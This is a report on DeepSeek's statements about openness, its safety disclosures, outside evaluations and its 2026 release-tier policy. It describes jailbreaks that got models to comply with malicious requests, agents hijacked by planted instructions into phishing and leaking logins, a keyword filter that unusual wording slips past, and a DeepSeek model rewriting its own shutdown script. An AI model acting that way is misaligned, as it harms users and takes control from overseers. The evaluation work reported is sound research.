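# DeepSeek on AI safety and open release: what its leaders say, what it publishes, and who decides

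## Who leads DeepSeek, and what have they said about openness and danger?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, its chief executive, founded it in 2023 out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had built on computer-driven trading. The company develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It became known worldwide in January 2025 with R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 was built on V3, a general model that DeepSeek had released a month earlier, and anyone can download both.

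DeepSeek's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* describes as machine intelligence that can understand or learn tasks like a human being. People in the field disagree about exactly what counts as AGI, but Liang has told investors that this does not stop him from pursuing it. DeepSeek's mission statement talks of "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, pointed out in its annotated translation *Deepseek* that the statement mentions neither safety nor any stakes for humanity.

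Liang seldom speaks in public. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report from January 2025, counted two media interviews, both with the Chinese outlet Waves. Since then, minutes have leaked from a long meeting he held with investors in 2026, and a senior researcher, Chen Deli, has spoken at a conference in his place. Until DeepSeek published a risk policy in December 2026, outsiders learned most of what they knew about its leaders' thinking from those four occasions.

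### Open weights and the hosted service

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them can run the models. It usually calls this "open source", but "open weights" is more exact because it doesn't publish its training data. DeepSeek has released every model since R1 under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. The licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice.

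When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on its own machines, and people reach the model through a website, an app or an API. An API lets other firms' software send requests, which those firms pay for by the token (a word or part of one). The host can refuse a request, close an account or replace a faulty model overnight. It has no such control over downloaded copies, and nobody can recall them once they are in circulation. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, including training it to stop refusing harmful requests.

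DeepSeek hosts its model and also offers it for download. Liang told his investors that the two versions are the same and that the company does not keep a better one for itself.

### Why a hedge fund went into AI

The first of two interviews by Waves, part of the Chinese business-media group 36Kr, was *The Madness of High-Flyer* in May 2023. In it, Yu 于 (2023) asked Liang why a trading fund would want to build large models. The fund already had the hardware. It had spent about 200 million yuan on a first cluster of 1,100 GPUs, the processors on which companies train AI, and a billion yuan on a second with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. At most five companies in China then had more than 10,000 GPUs. Many people assumed that High-Flyer wanted the chips to predict prices, but Liang said that a few cards would have been enough for that.

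He gave curiosity as the reason. Many of High-Flyer's original staff had worked on AI and had tried several fields before finance, and he called AGI "probably one of the hardest things we can do next". He also wanted to test a conjecture that human thinking may be a process that takes place in language, in which case something like human intelligence might emerge from a language model. He said that basic research returns little and that anyone looking for a commercial reason probably would not find one. The venture capitalists he had approached wanted products and a quick exit, so High-Flyer funded the work from its research budget.

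In 2023, before DeepSeek had released a model, he spoke briefly and rather tentatively about openness. "What we are thinking now", he said, was to share most of the training results publicly and combine that with a business. He wanted even a small app to be able to use large models cheaply, and he did not want a few people and companies to monopolise the technology. He said the big firms would tie their models to their own platforms, while DeepSeek's would be open. He worried about who would control AI, but did not bring up what people might do with it.

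### The case for openness in 2024

By the second interview, in July 2024, DeepSeek had a model that people wanted to copy. V2, released that May, cost one yuan per million tokens to run, about a seventieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and had set off a price war among Chinese developers. Part of the saving came from redesigning the model's attention mechanism, the component that relates each word to the others. The new design used between 5% and 13% as much memory as the usual one. DeepSeek had published the method, and the interviewer asked what would protect a business that gave away its inventions.

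Liang began by arguing that secrecy protects little. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says the moats that closed source creates around a disruptive technology are "temporary", and that even OpenAI's secrecy cannot stop others from catching up. He said the lasting advantage is the team, whose members build up know-how through their work and form an organisation that can innovate again. A competitor cannot acquire that by reading a paper. Later he made the same point about Nvidia, whose chips hold no secrets in theory but would take a new team years to match.

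If so, DeepSeek gives up little by publishing. Liang said that open source and papers "do not cost us anything" and that engineers take satisfaction in seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said it earns a company respect and makes it attractive to join.

Liang also argued that as China grew richer, it should contribute and stop "freeriding". For thirty years, he said, Chinese firms had waited for others to invent things and then made money on applications. He thought the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, rather than the year or two people spoke of. He said Nvidia's lead came from the efforts of a whole Western technical community, while Chinese chipmakers struggled because they had only second-hand information. China needed such a community too, he argued, with someone at the frontier.

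The interviewer then noted that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both started open and later closed, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. "We will not change to closed source," Liang replied. He added that having a strong technical ecosystem "first" was more important. Cosmia Nebula, who translated both of Yu's interviews into English, also uses "first" in her version. Liang's promise has no conditions, but his reason for it applies to a particular stage of development and could weaken at a later one.

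### Does the case hold for a dangerous model?

More of Liang's reasons for openness are commercial than he let on. A reputation for openness helps DeepSeek recruit, and he hoped that other companies would build products on its models, which would spare it from making applications itself. His points about respect and accomplishment are cultural, as he said, and his wish for China to contribute is national. These reasons all address the concern that competitors will copy DeepSeek's work. Some hold up better than others when the concern is that a model could help someone break into a hospital's network or design a pathogen.

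The weakest claim is "do not cost us anything", because "us" refers to DeepSeek, the publisher. If somebody misuses a downloaded model, the harm falls on other people and doesn't appear in DeepSeek's accounts.

It is less clear what Liang's claim about temporary moats implies about the danger of open release. Even if withholding a model only delays criminals, as secrecy only delays rivals on his account, that delay may be valuable. Six months' lead may mean little to a company but a great deal to people who need the time to repair vulnerable software. Liang granted in the same interview that replication "requires time and cost".

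His point about the team could even support holding a model back. If the company's value lies in its people, it gives up little by keeping one model's weights private, and it can still earn respect by publishing papers. Building an ecosystem does require releasing weights that others can build on, but not necessarily those of the most capable model.

Liang's strongest argument is the one from 2023, that a few companies should not own the technology. The more powerful a model is, the more it matters who controls it, and concentrated control is a danger too. But someone has to weigh that danger against misuse, and Liang didn't do so in either interview.

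AI risk did not come up in Liang's 2024 interview. He expected AGI in "two, five, or ten years" and certainly within his lifetime. The closest he came to discussing social harm was an aside that in his home province of Guangdong, even the chance to drive a taxi might soon be gone. The interviewer asked about prices, talent and strategy but never about safety, so Liang's silence is only weak evidence of his views on it. He could have raised the subject when asked about the endgame for large models, but he described a supply chain of specialised companies instead.

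### What Liang told investors in 2026

The longest record of Liang's views is also the least reliable. It comes from a talk to investors, which OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates to 20 May 2026, around the time of the company's first outside funding round. The record became public in July, and more than one version exists. The compilers of one version, which a Chinese outlet ran on 23 July, said they had lightly edited more than three hours of talk. Sinocism (2026) translated the introduction to that version. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which despite its title contains only selected questions and answers, was based on a PDF and warned that Liang had not confirmed the recording.

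The minutes are probably genuine in substance. They cover four hours in specific and sometimes indiscreet detail, and ChinaTalk relays a report that the leak made Liang so angry that he paused a new funding round. Their exact wording is less reliable. In the Chinese text, the speakers discuss catching up with models called "Office" and "MIS", which look like automatic transcription errors for Opus and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic. The Low Down interpreted a variant of "MIS" as a piece of DeepSeek's own training software.

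Much of the meeting was about how DeepSeek can make money from models it gives away. Its main income comes from businesses that pay to use its hosted models through the API, but another firm could download the weights and sell the same service for less. Liang answered that DeepSeek sets its prices so that a server pays for itself in about ten months, which means a server that lasts five years brings in about six times what it cost. He said other firms could not run the models as efficiently and would make no profit at that price. If DeepSeek had wanted a hundredfold return, openness would have hurt it, because a host with costs twenty times as high could still have undercut it.

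An earlier disclosure gives this some support. ChinaTalk recounts that in February 2025, DeepSeek put a day's theoretical income from R1 at $562,027 and its profit at 545% of cost, which makes income about six and a half times cost. DeepSeek had priced every token at R1's full rate, and said its actual income was much lower.

By Liang's account, then, open weights pay only for a company that limits the share of the economy it seeks, and he made "restraint" the theme of the meeting. If AI came to account for a fifth of the economy, he argued, a company that wanted 5% of world output would lose to one content with 1%, which would lose to one content with 0.1%, and so on until the share was too small for a business to survive. He had said in 2023 that a few firms should not own AI, and he now argued that competition would prevent it.

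He told the investors that DeepSeek would keep releasing its models and that the strongest one would probably be open too, because he saw no benefit in closing it. He did not consider preventing misuse, which would be one benefit. His statement was less firm than the one he made in 2024. He said he was glad for others, including rivals, to run DeepSeek's models. His one worry was that they might set the models up badly and get poor answers or high bills.

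Liang expected China to do in AI what it has done in manufacturing, which is to produce the most at the lowest price, with quality close to the best. ChinaTalk describes this role as a "token factory" for the world, with America keeping its lead in capability for now. Liang attributed nearly all of that lead to computing power. China was a year or two behind with a twentieth of America's computing power, and he wanted to cut the gap to six months or even three.

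ChinaTalk also noticed that in four hours the dangers of AGI "never come up". The fuller Chinese text bears this out. Liang does use the word "risk", but for the risk in buying equipment and, above all, the risk that his staff might leave, which he called the company's greatest. He treated hallucination, a model's habit of stating falsehoods with confidence, as a product problem that DeepSeek would fix but not as a priority. (The text does not support ChinaTalk on every point. ChinaTalk has Liang drawing inspiration from Bell Labs, the old research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. In The Low Down's translation it is an investor who brings up Bell Labs, and Liang answers that DeepSeek has no model to imitate.)

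Liang's omission of danger is more telling here than in 2024 because this time he discussed AI that improves itself. He laid out a path on which models first learn to learn continually, as a new employee does in the first months of a job, and then help to build their successors. After that, progress might become "non-linear", in The Low Down's translation, since AI would be speeding up AI research. He hoped AGI would "iterate the next version of the model" before it had a robot body. Many safety researchers think this is the stage at which people are most likely to lose control of an AI system, meaning that they can no longer reliably steer, change or shut it down. Liang presented it as the fastest and least tiring route. He may still think about danger, since he was speaking to investors, who want good news, and none of them asked about it. But he described machines improving machines at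 length to people who were about to trust him with billions of yuan, and felt no need to reassure them.

### Chen Deli at Wuzhen

Six months before that meeting, Chen Deli, one of Liang's researchers, had sounded much gloomier. RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) reported that on 7 November 2025 he told a government-organised internet conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. The conference was in Wuzhen, in the same province as Hangzhou, and he was on stage with the heads of five other technology companies from the area.

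Chen was asked about DeepSeek's success and how its open approach would help AI advance. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, he said AI would be a great help to people in the short term. In five to ten years it would be good enough to take over some of their work, putting jobs at risk. In ten to twenty years it could take over the rest, and society would face "a massive challenge". Technology companies would then have to act as "defender". He said he was "extremely positive" about the technology but negative about what it could do to society.

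Chang, in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, adds one concrete duty, that companies should openly disclose which professions are likely to disappear. Otherwise, "defender" is vague. Reuters quoted no specific commitment by DeepSeek, and Chen did not explain how a company that aims to automate human work would defend people from the result. The danger he described comes from AI that works as its makers intend and leaves people without jobs. Reuters did not mention misuse of downloaded models or loss of control, which are separate problems. Liang raised the same prospect of job losses when he told investors that a model able to learn on the job could replace a company's employees, but he saw it as a milestone.

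Chen appeared on DeepSeek's behalf, and some of what he said was in the company's voice. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reports that the other five founders came in person and that Liang sent Chen to represent him. AI Proem's *China’s AI ‘Six Dragons’ Mapped Out Ambitions and Caution in Wuzhen* quotes Chen as saying that DeepSeek had followed an open-source approach "with the goal of achieving AGI" since it began. His subject was also delicate. Thorbecke's Bloomberg column, *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (2025), called it a topic that Beijing had "spent years trying to bury". A company this guarded probably had some idea of what Chen would say, though that is a guess.

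But Chen was speaking for himself when he expressed pessimism in answer to a panel question, and Liang did not raise it with his investors the following May. Chen was also not formally in charge of such matters. DeepSeek already had a head of AI governance, Wu Shaoqing, who according to tech360.tv had joined a panel on ethical guard rails in Hangzhou earlier in the year Chen spoke. Chen's remarks are good evidence that a senior researcher could voice serious worry in public while identified with DeepSeek, but weak evidence of a company position and even weaker evidence of any plan to act on one.

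## How much has DeepSeek disclosed about the safety of its models?

DeepSeek published almost nothing about the safety of its models until September 2025, eight months after R1 had made it famous. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, released with V3 in December 2024, covers tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming, long documents and Chinese, but reports no test of whether the model would help someone do harm. The 87.0 that V3 scored in a column headed "Safety" comes from RewardBench, which measures how well a model judges other models' answers, so a model could score well and still give harmful answers itself.

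The researchers also used "constitutional AI", a technique from Anthropic in which a model assesses answers against written principles and then learns from those assessments. They reported "notable alignment effects" but didn't list the principles. They acknowledged only practical limitations: V3 needs a lot of hardware, which could burden small teams, and it could run faster. They named four directions for future research, none of which was safety.

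The first R1 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, followed in January 2025. It describes a second round of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its answers) meant to improve R1's "helpfulness and harmlessness". For general questions, the rewards came from other models that stood in for human preferences. The preprint gives no results that would let readers judge whether this safety training worked.

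### The safety report in Nature

In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised account, the DeepSeek-AI Team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its supplement contains a safety report of about eleven pages, which the first preprint lacked. The referees probably influenced the decision to add it.

The safety report begins by saying that open sharing spreads advanced technology but "also introduces potential risks of misuse". Liang, the paper's corresponding author, had not made this point in his interviews and did not make it to investors eight months later. The paper's ethics statement is more specific. It says that people who get round R1's safeguards can obtain dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, and that R1's stronger reasoning makes those plans more workable. It adds that anyone can train a public model further and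 weaken its protections. DeepSeek's researchers rated R1 on its own as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated it "superior" with DeepSeek's filter added.

### How the filter works

The filter, which DeepSeek calls a "risk control system", runs on the company's own service. After each exchange, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. The system sends the question and R1's answer to V3 only if a keyword matches. The accompanying prompt gives V3 the role of a "content safety manager" and sets out eleven standards. V3 writes an analysis and lists the numbers of any standards the answer breaks. The system uses that review to decide whether to withdraw the exchange.

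DeepSeek published the whole prompt but not the list of keywords. The list matters because V3 reviews a conversation only if the user's question contains a listed keyword. A harmful request in unusual words could therefore get through, and so could an innocent question that draws a harmful answer.

The standards forbid help with weapons, drugs, "controlled biochemicals" and hacking. They also forbid profanity, predictions of an earthquake or stock market crash in the next six months, and advice on bypassing network restrictions. The second standard requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", which in China cover political speech as well as crime. An answer may therefore be withdrawn even if it isn't dangerous.

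### R1 on public benchmarks

DeepSeek reported R1's results on six public benchmarks. They cover social bias, requests for illegal goods, hostile prompts that Anthropic collected from attempts to provoke a model, and questions that a model should refuse. One benchmark also checks that a model does not refuse harmless questions. Four scores came from HELM, an evaluation platform at Stanford, and DeepSeek ran the other two tests itself.

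R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100 across six tests with the filter and 85.9 without it. The entire drop comes from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where R1 scored 89.3 with the filter and 35.0 without it. DeepSeek gave a single score for R1 on each of the other five tests, all between 94 and 98.

Other models did much better on HarmBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic, scored 83.3, and Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 83.0. Even V3 without the filter scored 67.0.

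The DeepSeek-AI Team attributed R1's poor result of 35.0 to requests for copyrighted material. For example, when asked for the lyrics of Louis Armstrong's "What a Wonderful World", R1 supplied them, and this was scored as unsafe. If most of the failures were of this kind, the result would be a weak measure of how dangerous R1 is.

Copyright questions can explain only part of R1's low HarmBench score. If R1 failed all of them and averaged 96 on the rest, as it did across the other five benchmarks, they would have to make up nearly two-thirds of the test to bring its score down to 35. DeepSeek lists copyright as one of HarmBench's four parts and gives no breakdown of R1's failures. Unless that part is far bigger than the other three combined, R1 must have failed many questions on other subjects. Early in 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania also tried 50 harmful HarmBench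 prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them.

Some of the harmful material was in R1's written reasoning. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and scored only the final answer, R1's safety score without the filter rose from 35.0 to 58.0. Hiding the reasoning does little to make open release safer, because anyone who runs R1 on their own machines can read it.

The HarmBench scores DeepSeek reports are not directly comparable with scores published elsewhere, because DeepSeek found the smaller model that usually does the scoring unreliable and used GPT-4o instead. It also counted every refusal by a filter as a safe answer.

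### DeepSeek's own questions

DeepSeek also wrote its own test, with 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 categories of harmful content, from cybercrime and gambling to religious discrimination and marriage ethics. English translations brought the total to 1,120 questions. GPT-4o classified each answer as unsafe, a refusal, or a safe answer that dealt with the question and pointed out the risks. On a sample, its classifications matched those of human reviewers more than 95% of the time.

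The first two columns of figures below are DeepSeek's, and the third is what remains after subtracting them from 100.

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Refusals (%) | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 85.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 17.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 80.8 |
| V3 without filter | 17.6 | 8.1 | 74.3 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 69.3 |
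| R1 without filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 |

With the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers about as rarely as OpenAI's o1 and Claude, mainly by refusing more often. Its refusals rose by about five points more than its unsafe answers fell, so the filter also blocked some answers that GPT-4o would have judged safe. o1 refused half the questions. Claude did best overall because it rarely refused and rarely gave an unsafe answer, and DeepSeek's researchers also said it did best.

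Without the filter, R1 had the highest share of unsafe answers in the table. The authors wrote that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, but that is true only of the filtered service, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of those questions. Without the filter, the share was 28.9%, the highest of any model tested.

DeepSeek then translated the questions into 50 languages. Filtered R1 scored 85.9% across them, close to Claude's 88.3%, and unfiltered R1 scored 74.2%, about the same as GPT-4o. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, so a model that refused every question would score 80%, more than unfiltered R1.

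The gap between unfiltered R1 and the filtered service was widest when testers tried to manipulate the models into answering. Unfiltered R1 then gave unsafe answers about 86% of the time, far more than any other model tested, compared with about 4% for the filtered service.

### What people get when they download R1

Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek hosts the same model it gives away. The weights may be the same, but the hosted model also has a filter. Liu (2026) points out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the hosted service's guardrails do not come with the weights. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model that scored 35.0 on HarmBench and gave unsafe answers to a quarter of DeepSeek's own questions.

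DeepSeek's researchers wrote that open models face more serious problems with manipulation because local copies have no filter. They advised developers to build a filter like DeepSeek's and suggested that each developer could adapt the standards. A company that puts R1 into a customer-service chatbot has good reason to take that advice, since an offensive or illegal answer could embarrass it. But the risk of misuse that the researchers acknowledge comes mostly from people who want R1's help with a crime, and they have no reason to add a filter.

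For such a person, even the unfiltered figures may be too reassuring, because they describe R1 as DeepSeek released it, with its safety training intact. DeepSeek concedes in the ethics statement that further training could undo those protections, but the safety report includes no test of R1 after an attempt to do so. Such a test would show how much protection the safety training provides once the weights are public.

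DeepSeek could fairly reply that not every unsafe answer is dangerous. Its safety categories include insults, stereotypes and bad advice about marriage, and failures there can be unpleasant without enabling a catastrophe. A high rate of unsafe answers shows that R1 will answer harmful questions, but not how much its answers would help someone do harm.

### The dangers that DeepSeek left out

To find that out, testers have to measure what a model can do, for example by checking whether it can find and exploit flaws in real software, or whether its advice would get a novice closer to making a biological weapon. To test for loss of control, they put a model in a simulated setting and see whether it resists being shut down or deceives the people supervising it. The safety report contains no tests of these kinds. The closest it comes is a cybercrime category with 40 of the 1,120 questions, and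 those show only whether R1 will respond.

The omission is odd because DeepSeek wrote in the ethics statement that better reasoning makes a plan for explosives more workable. If so, R1 ought to be measurably more dangerous than V3, but DeepSeek published no measurement of the difference.

DeepSeek has reportedly run evaluations of these more serious risks without publishing them, and its safety report doesn't mention any. If the claim is true, the company was more careful than its papers suggest, but outsiders can't tell what it tested, how R1 did, or whether a bad result would have stopped the release. One outside test of loss of control appeared in late November 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026), the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown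 script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them.

### What outside testers found

The US government's main assessment of DeepSeek came out in the same month as the Nature paper. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its revision R1-0528 and the later V3.1) with four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for the American models.

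CAISI also tested a danger that DeepSeek's safety report had not covered. An agent is a model that carries out tasks for a user, such as dealing with email, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions where it will come across them. The victim is the user, who may have no wish to misuse the model. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

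NIST published the findings with a statement from the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", and the evaluation carried out a White House plan that refers to "adversary" AI, so NIST was not a neutral party. Still, the main security finding is hard to dismiss as politics, because DeepSeek's own researchers had found much the same weakness in R1 without its filter. NIST and DeepSeek used different tests, so their respective figures of 94% and 86% don't show that the later model was worse, but they give no sign that it was much better. The American models NIST tested included gpt-oss, which OpenAI offers for download, so the comparison was not simply between open weights and filtered services.

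Researchers in China also tested these models. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), by Zhang, Lei and colleagues at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, examined smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The researchers used a Chinese-language benchmark called CHiSafetyBench and also worked on making the models safer. Open weights made that work possible, because they let outsiders train a model to refuse more reliably as well as to drop its refusals.

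### V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and described it in a short model card, a document that sets out a model's basic properties. The card covers V4's architecture, size, licence, intended uses and training data, including efforts to keep personal information out of training (DeepSeek, 2026). It contains no safety test results, and so less about safety than the supplement on R1 from seven months earlier.

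Under the acceptable use policy in V4's card, API users must follow DeepSeek's terms of service. For people who download the weights, the card refers only to the MIT licence, so DeepSeek gave up legal as well as technical control over how they use the model.

The published measurement of what V4 could do in a dangerous field again came from CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) estimates, from a subset, that the model would score 32% on a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges like those security students solve for practice. That equalled the score of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and was less than half of GPT-5.5's 71%. Across all fields, CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the best American models.

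These results suggest that V4 gave hackers little beyond what they could already get from an American service, although no host can stop them if they run a downloaded copy. In that evaluation, CAISI measured V4's abilities and costs but not its safeguards, such as how often it refuses to help with an attack. DeepSeek's model card does not report that refusal rate either.

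## When will DeepSeek withhold a model from public download?

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and tell the public what their models could and could not do. The commitments were voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking them. DeepSeek released V3 that month without showing whether it was safe.

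The commitments also set no level of danger above which a company should withhold a model's weights. DeepSeek set one two years later, on 3 December 2026, when it posted a 12-page "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" in the Transparency Center on its website. Under the policy, DeepSeek will not publish the weights of a model that is as capable as the best closed models in a dangerous field, unless DeepSeek's own analysis shows that the remaining risk is safely below a red line, a level of risk that no released model may reach. A model that only matches the best open one faces lighter conditions, and weaker models can be released much as before.

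Liang's 2024 promise never to go closed had no such exceptions. DeepSeek still says it is committed to open weights. According to Zhao's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), a report in the *Beijing News*, the company says it aims to manage the risks of open release while keeping its value, and does not treat openness as a risk in itself.

### What DeepSeek will test

The policy covers four areas of risk:

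- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological risks, such as help with designing a weapon;
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception on a large scale;
- loss of control.

DeepSeek defines loss of control in the usual way, and Zhao lists the model behaviors that would count: deception, seeking power, resisting changes to its goals, copying or improving itself, and building other AI systems on its own. Seven months earlier, Liang had presented investors with the goal of AI that builds its own successor.

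In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators have to establish what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu illustrates the difference between ability and tendency by distinguishing a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to from one that does.

That distinction between ability and inclination is useful for the hosted service, where DeepSeek controls how the model behaves. It is less reassuring for downloaded weights, because users can train the model to be more deceptive. Adding an ability is harder than adding an inclination, so a model's abilities are a better guide to what a determined criminal could do with a download.

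DeepSeek approves the hosted service and the open weights separately, so a model may be approved for one but not the other. Before it publishes weights, it tests the model again with the hosted service's filters turned off. R1 did much worse without those filters. News accounts of the policy don't mention any test of a model after someone has trained it to stop refusing requests, and the safety report on R1 didn't include one either.

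### The three tiers

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek compares models separately in each risk area rather than by overall rankings. A model with mediocre average scores could still be the most capable in the world in one risk area.

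| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, testing without filters, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

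The fullest account of the conditions is Cheng's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx. For an L2 model, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that keep working after release, which might include removing dangerous material from the training data. It must also consider releasing the model in stages. Cheng lists testing without filters as a condition for L2, but Liu reports that it applies to every model DeepSeek plans to open.

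For its red lines, DeepSeek refers to categories in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published jointly. The evaluators judge how likely and severe each harm is, and how uncertain they are about those judgments. They also record how much the release would add to existing danger and how much it would contribute to a build-up of danger over time.

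DeepSeek will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. According to Ifeng Tech, a Chinese news site, the company's options are to pause the release, substitute another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability.

DeepSeek's internal AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee oversees all this and must approve the open release of any L2 or L3 model. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. They may invite outside experts when necessary. So the people who build and sell the models help decide whether to release them, though DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of those that manage its release, according to ChinaTechNews.

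### How a model can change tier without changing

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that succeeds in 60 of 100 simulated attacks on computer networks. The best open-weight model succeeds in 50 and the best closed model in 80. In the other three risk areas, DeepSeek's model is weaker than the best open one. (The numbers are invented, and DeepSeek would look at more than one test.)

The model is L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else. Nobody can publish only the harmless parts of a model's weights, so the L2 conditions apply to the whole release. DeepSeek analyses how close the model comes to a red line, strengthens its safeguards, tests it without filters and takes the results to the committee. If the committee refuses the release, DeepSeek can still offer the model through its app and API, provided the model passes the separate approval for hosting.

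Three months later, a rival publishes an open-weight model that succeeds in 65 attacks. DeepSeek's model is now weaker than the strongest open one, which makes it L1. It no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's consent, even though its ability to break into networks hasn't changed.

The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves. If a closed developer raises the best score from 80 to 95, a DeepSeek model that scores 85 drops from L3 to L2. The reverse could happen if closed developers slow down. Liu reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for safety work. If the leading American companies pause, DeepSeek can catch up sooner and with a less dangerous model than it otherwise would, so its policy would become stricter, at least for a while.

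DeepSeek can reasonably defend relative tiers on the grounds that a release should be judged by how much danger it adds to what is already available. In the example, a criminal who cannot get DeepSeek's model can download the rival's, which is better at the job. Keeping DeepSeek's weights private would then barely inconvenience the criminal, while depriving researchers and businesses of a useful model.

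The defence works as long as the two models are substitutes. They may not be if DeepSeek's model is much cheaper to run, and low cost has been the company's main attraction since 2024. A criminal who could afford a few attempts with the rival's model might afford thousands with DeepSeek's.

A harder problem is that the least careful publisher sets the standard for everyone who compares their models with its own. DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 even if the rival in the example had released its model without any safety tests. DeepSeek's own releases can have the same effect, because an L2 model it publishes may become the strongest open model, which other developers then measure theirs against. The total danger could keep growing even if each release adds only a little.

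DeepSeek seems to have recognized this danger, since its evaluators must record how much a release adds to cumulative risk. The company could withhold even an L1 model under its rule against releasing any model with unacceptable risk. But Cheng and Liu describe red-line analysis only for L2 and L3, so it is unclear what would lead anyone to invoke that rule for L1, the tier where small steps are most dangerous.

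### What Concordia AI found

DeepSeek's recent models would probably have passed easily, so for now the stricter tiers apply to models it hopes to build. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, examined the version of V4 Pro released on 13 August and found that its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and the best closed models in every area tested. Those results would place the model at L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could release the weights without asking the committee. NIST had also found the April version to be well behind the leading American models in general ability.

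The assessment is the most thorough public test of a DeepSeek model for these dangers. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations in an 84-page report, of which 16 test what the model can do, 13 test how it tends to behave and 7 test how well it withstands attack. Concordia AI compared the model with the April version, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It ran all the tests through an API, without access to the model's inner workings, and tested the model with and without added guardrails.

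Concordia AI found that the model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not on its own carry out a complete attack on a live target. The model beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help a user troubleshoot laboratory work. When testers adapted their attacks to get around its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 of those points, with the largest gain in biology.

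The figures for rewriting shutdown scripts, 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them, also come from this assessment. The higher figure applies to downloaders, even those with no bad intentions, such as a business that runs the model as an agent on its own computers and only wants an assistant that stops when told.

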